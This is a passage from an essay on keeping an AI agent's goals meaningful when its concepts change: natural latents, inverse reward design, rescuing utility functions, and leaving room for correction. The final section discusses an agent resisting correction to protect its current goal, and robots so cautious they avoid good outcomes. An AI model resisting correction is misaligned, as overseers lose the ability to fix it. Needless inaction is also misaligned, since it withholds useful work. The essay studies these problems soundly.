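- Redundancy: either set of observations is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Bob may use a completely different latent, as long as it also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's latent then determines Alice's. Hold Bob's latent fixed. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But by redundancy, both always equal Alice's latent, so they always equal each other. Two dice thrown separately can't match every time unless each die only ever shows one number, and for the same reason Alice's latent can't vary while Bob's is fixed.

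For example, a bag contains two types of coin, one that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and one that does so 40 per cent of the time. Alice draws a coin and tosses it 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. The coin's type satisfies mediation, because the tosses are independent once we know it. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy, because a 60 per cent coin has only about a 1 in 10 billion chance of not landing heads more often than tails in a batch. Redundancy needs large batches, because a single toss would tell Alice very little about the type. Bob might describe the coin by how the metal is distributed inside it. If his description explains why the two batches resemble each other, it must also determine the coin's type.

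Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch of tosses. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the latent, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

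Temperature is another of their examples. Any reasonably large chunk of a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine its temperature, and distant chunks are otherwise unrelated. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, whose temperature goal lost its definition in the quantum model. Alice can check both conditions within her own model, without imagining Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same check to see whether their concepts will survive into theories nobody has thought of yet.

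The check won't work for every concept. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, and a commenter in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* points out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors can't determine. Whether someone is in pain may be one of them.

### When the new theory predicts something else

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every possible outcome of X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about other observations. The proof needs this because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) have to be equal in Bob's model too. But scientists usually adopt a new theory because it predicts something different.

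*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows with a counterexample that close predictions aren't enough. Alice is almost certain that a communication channel copies a million-bit message perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that its output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about 1 in a quadrillion. On the Kullback-Leibler measure that de Blanc also used, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, and 50 matching bits in a row would bring Bob to even odds between the two views. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message, and Bob's is empty.

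Some commenters replied that Alice and Bob hold such different views that we shouldn't expect their concepts to match. That seems right, but it doesn't help a designer much, because a physicist who gives a radical theory a tiny probability and accepts it after one decisive experiment is in the same position as Bob.

Researchers have tried to repair the guarantee in several ways. A later addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proves a bound for models that differ, but the bound weakens as the number of variables grows. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the shortest computer programs that reproduce the data. This avoids the counterexample but assumes that both agents have the same data and the same programming language. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*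 shows that if a latent stays natural over a mixture of models however we weight them, it is natural over each one. This protects a concept only against models that somebody has put into the mixture. According to *Elementary Condensation*, Sam Eisenstat's newer theory of condensation (2025) implies that any two agents who divide up the same data well enough will agree on the concepts in it.

In the example of the two colonies, let X₁ be the colonists' report of whether their outages overlapped and X₂ the report of a passing ship's crew, both corrected for light's travel time. In a Newtonian model the two reports agree except for independent errors, so "the outages overlapped" passes both conditions. The guarantee holds for slow ships. Even at the speed of the fastest spacecraft so far, relativity shifts the timing by only about a day, while the gap between the outages is 37 days. Relativity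 therefore predicts the same reports, which in relativity are settled by whether the outages overlap in the colonies' rest frame.

But relativity predicts that the reports will differ for a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. The guarantee therefore fails in the same case as the goal, and a Newtonian designer could not have known this from her own model.

She could still have used the two conditions as a warning. The agent could record the range of observations over which it had confirmed that a concept was natural, and treat the goal as unreliable outside that range. She could have known without relativity that nobody had compared the reports of observers moving at a tenth of the speed of light. Lee and Yang similarly asked whether existing experiments had tested parity conservation in weak interactions.

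### Reading the stated goal as evidence

Another approach is to stop treating the stated goal as final. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She pictures places with only dirt and grass, and writes a reward function that works well there. It never occurs to her that the robot might meet lava, so a robot that takes her function literally may drive into the lava.

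Their robot instead asks what she probably wanted, given the places she was thinking of. It assumes that she is more likely to write a function if the resulting behaviour would be good, by her true standard, in those places. If w is her true goal, w̃ the goal she wrote down and M̃ the environment she had in mind, then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the expected value, according to w, of what the robot would do in M̃ if it followed w̃. The number β represents how good a designer the robot takes her to be. The robot then uses Bayes' theorem to work back from the stated goal to the possible true ones. Because M̃ contains no lava, a goal that forbids lava explains what she wrote just as well as a goal that ignores it.

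The robot also has to act cautiously under this uncertainty. Suppose each step loses the robot 1 point, and a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. A short path takes 4 steps and crosses one lava square, while a detour around it takes 8 steps. The short path scores −4 on average, which is better than the detour's −8, but it scores −14 in the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case, because a robot that averages over the possible goals behaves as if it were certain of the average.

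In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when its sensors supplied only 50 numbers for each square and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier's design presupposed that there was no other terrain, so it could classify lava as a target.

### When the true goal is not among the candidates

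The method works only if the robot gives some probability to the true goal, or to something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it would probably fail if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue and scored each square by a weighted sum of the three. In their maps the target is yellow, lava is red and grass is green. Pure yellow is equal amounts of red and green light, so its score would have to equal red's score plus green's. No choice of weights could give the target a positive score and both lava and grass negative ones. Bayes' theorem would still spread all the probability over the available goals, and the result would not show that they were all wrong.

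Later work has improved the evidence about the intended goal more than the list of candidate goals. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and the robot combines them, assuming that her mistakes in different environments are independent. A shared presupposition violates that assumption because it produces the same mistake every time. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still needs a prior over a given set of possible goals. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) allows a much wider set, since the true reward can be any function that assigns scores to outcomes, but the outcomes are given in advance. If the description of an outcome leaves out the ship's frame of reference, no reward function over outcomes can take it into account.

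For the two colonies, the designer might have meant that the outages must not overlap by the colonists' clocks, by the ship's clocks, or by anyone's. In Newtonian physics these are three ways of saying the same thing. If she reduces them to one, the agent will be certain of its goal and have no reason for caution.

Suppose she keeps them separate. In another experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, two sensors always agreed during design but later disagreed, so that some squares registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant it to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised. The colonies' agent could treat the two sets of clocks the same way. Once it learned that they would disagree, it could delay B's outage from year 0.3 to year 0.6, so that the outages wouldn't overlap for the colonists or for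 a ship travelling from A to B at a tenth of the speed of light. To satisfy every possible observer, it would have to wait until year 4.2, when light from the end of A's outage reaches B.

This suggests that designers should not merge two versions of a goal just because the accepted theory implies that they always agree. Designers can follow this rule without having a rival theory, but someone still has to think of the ship's clocks. Endless other versions might conceivably differ too, and an agent that tried to satisfy all of them would hardly ever act.

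### Repairing a goal after the change

Designers can also plan what the agent should do once a concept has failed. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an online essay by Yudkowsky, recommends that if something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value the other thing in the same way.

The essay gives the example of people who value warmth in the world for its own sake, and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that nothing is really warm and stop caring about it, or that warmth is real and they now know what it consists of. Physics can't settle which reaction is right, because "only basic things have value" is not a claim about physics, and both views are internally consistent. Yudkowsky appeals to people who are still undecided, and argues that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing nothing, which is roughly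 what happens to Soares's diamond-making agent.

Heat is an easy case because the concept has one natural successor. Yudkowsky then supposes that people had valued "heat" in both fireplaces and chilli peppers. Discovering that these are two different physical things doesn't settle whether people should keep valuing both or decide that they had confused things that deserve different treatment.

Sometimes the nearest successor is the wrong one. Suppose people had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric and that they valued this fluid. The closest thing to caloric might be electricity, but it would be odd to start valuing that. They would do better to go back to the feelings about warmth they had before adopting the theory, and start again from there. Yudkowsky calls this "rewind and rescue".

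How far to rewind is an open question. Yudkowsky argues that many explicit moral theories are incoherent or evil, which is a reason to go back to simpler feelings. But people reached some of their best principles partly through factual mistakes. For example, Christian beliefs about souls contributed to opposition to slavery, and someone who rejected everything that depended on those beliefs could lose that opposition too.

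In ordinary life, "at the same time" has one natural successor, because everyone moves slowly and any reasonable frame gives the same answer. For the colonies and the ship it has several, since the overlap could be in the colonies' frame, in the ship's, or in any frame at all. The rule of valuing whatever the old thing consists of doesn't determine which one to use.

Rewinding could help. Suppose the designers wanted any ship in distress to be able to hear from at least one colony. The goal then fails only if a ship receives neither colony's signal, and all observers agree about what happens in one place. This version reveals a fault in the original schedule. A ship parked between the colonies, 2.15 light years from A and 1.85 from B, hears nothing from A from year 2.15 to year 2.35. B's outage starts 0.3 years later, but its signals have less far to travel, so the ship loses them for exactly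 the same period. The ship hears nothing from either colony for 73 days, although the outages never overlap for the colonists. The designers could have found this fault without relativity, because it follows from the time light takes to travel.

Rescuing a goal after one of its concepts fails can work well if the agent knows why its designers chose the goal. An agent that has only a formula has no reasons to go back to. Designers could store their reasons with the formula, along with examples of what they would count as success or failure, but the reasons and examples may contain the same presupposition as the formula. The agent also has to notice that the concept has failed, and it may never get a warning.

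### Leaving room for correction

A rescue can also go wrong. Yudkowsky points out that people can't rewrite their own minds, so someone who adopts a bad theory of value still has the old feelings and may "snap out of it". An artificial agent that overwrites its goal could lose that chance to recover. Designers might therefore keep the old goal on record, let people reverse a translation, and have the agent prefer reversible actions while its concepts are changing.

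An agent that is certain of its present goal may resist correction, because it will expect to achieve less of that goal once somebody changes it. An agent that treats the goal as evidence has a reason to listen, because a correction is further evidence, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be important. But the agent only has this reason if it is uncertain about the point being corrected. A Newtonian agent would see no point in asking whose clocks mattered. Designers could instead make the agent indifferent to correction. It would then gain nothing by resisting, but it would also have no reason to make sure that people could still correct it.

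Caution has drawbacks too. In one version of their method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot's starting position the same value under every candidate goal, so the robot tends to stay put when it can't tell which actions are good. They acknowledge that a robot this cautious would avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Staying put can also be dangerous. If the colonies' agent keeps postponing maintenance, the equipment may fail at both colonies.

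An agent may also find it hard to tell which actions are reversible, because it can check only the features its model represents. A diamond-making agent that doesn't distinguish between types of carbon might take a diamond apart, rebuild it with radioactive carbon-14, and conclude that it had put everything back. Correction can also come too late. If the people at B object to the schedule, their message takes at least four years to reach A, and both outages are over within six months, so the agent would have to consult them before it cut the power.

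The most serious difficulty is that the people who correct the agent may share its presuppositions. If the agent had asked a physicist in 1890 whether the outages should be separate for the colonists or for the ship, he would have said it made no difference. Asking more physicists would have produced the same answer with more confidence. People from other fields or machine-generated alternatives might have prompted a better answer, but somebody would still have had to take it seriously.

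People can also reject an improvement. Yudkowsky considers letting one person look at the results of different ways of extending human values and reject any that are horrifying. But he points out that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people thought so little of a glorious death in battle, and so have chosen an outcome that we would consider wrong.

Openness to correction would still probably have protected a goal that relied on absolute simultaneity. An agent given such a goal in 1700 would have waited two centuries for a correction, but the mistake would have done almost no harm in the meantime because nobody could travel fast enough for it to matter. Designers can't count on people finding a mistake before it does harm. If Williams's suggestion about the two halves of the brain is right, the harm is already happening, and the people who would have to correct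 an agent's concept of a person see nothing wrong with it.
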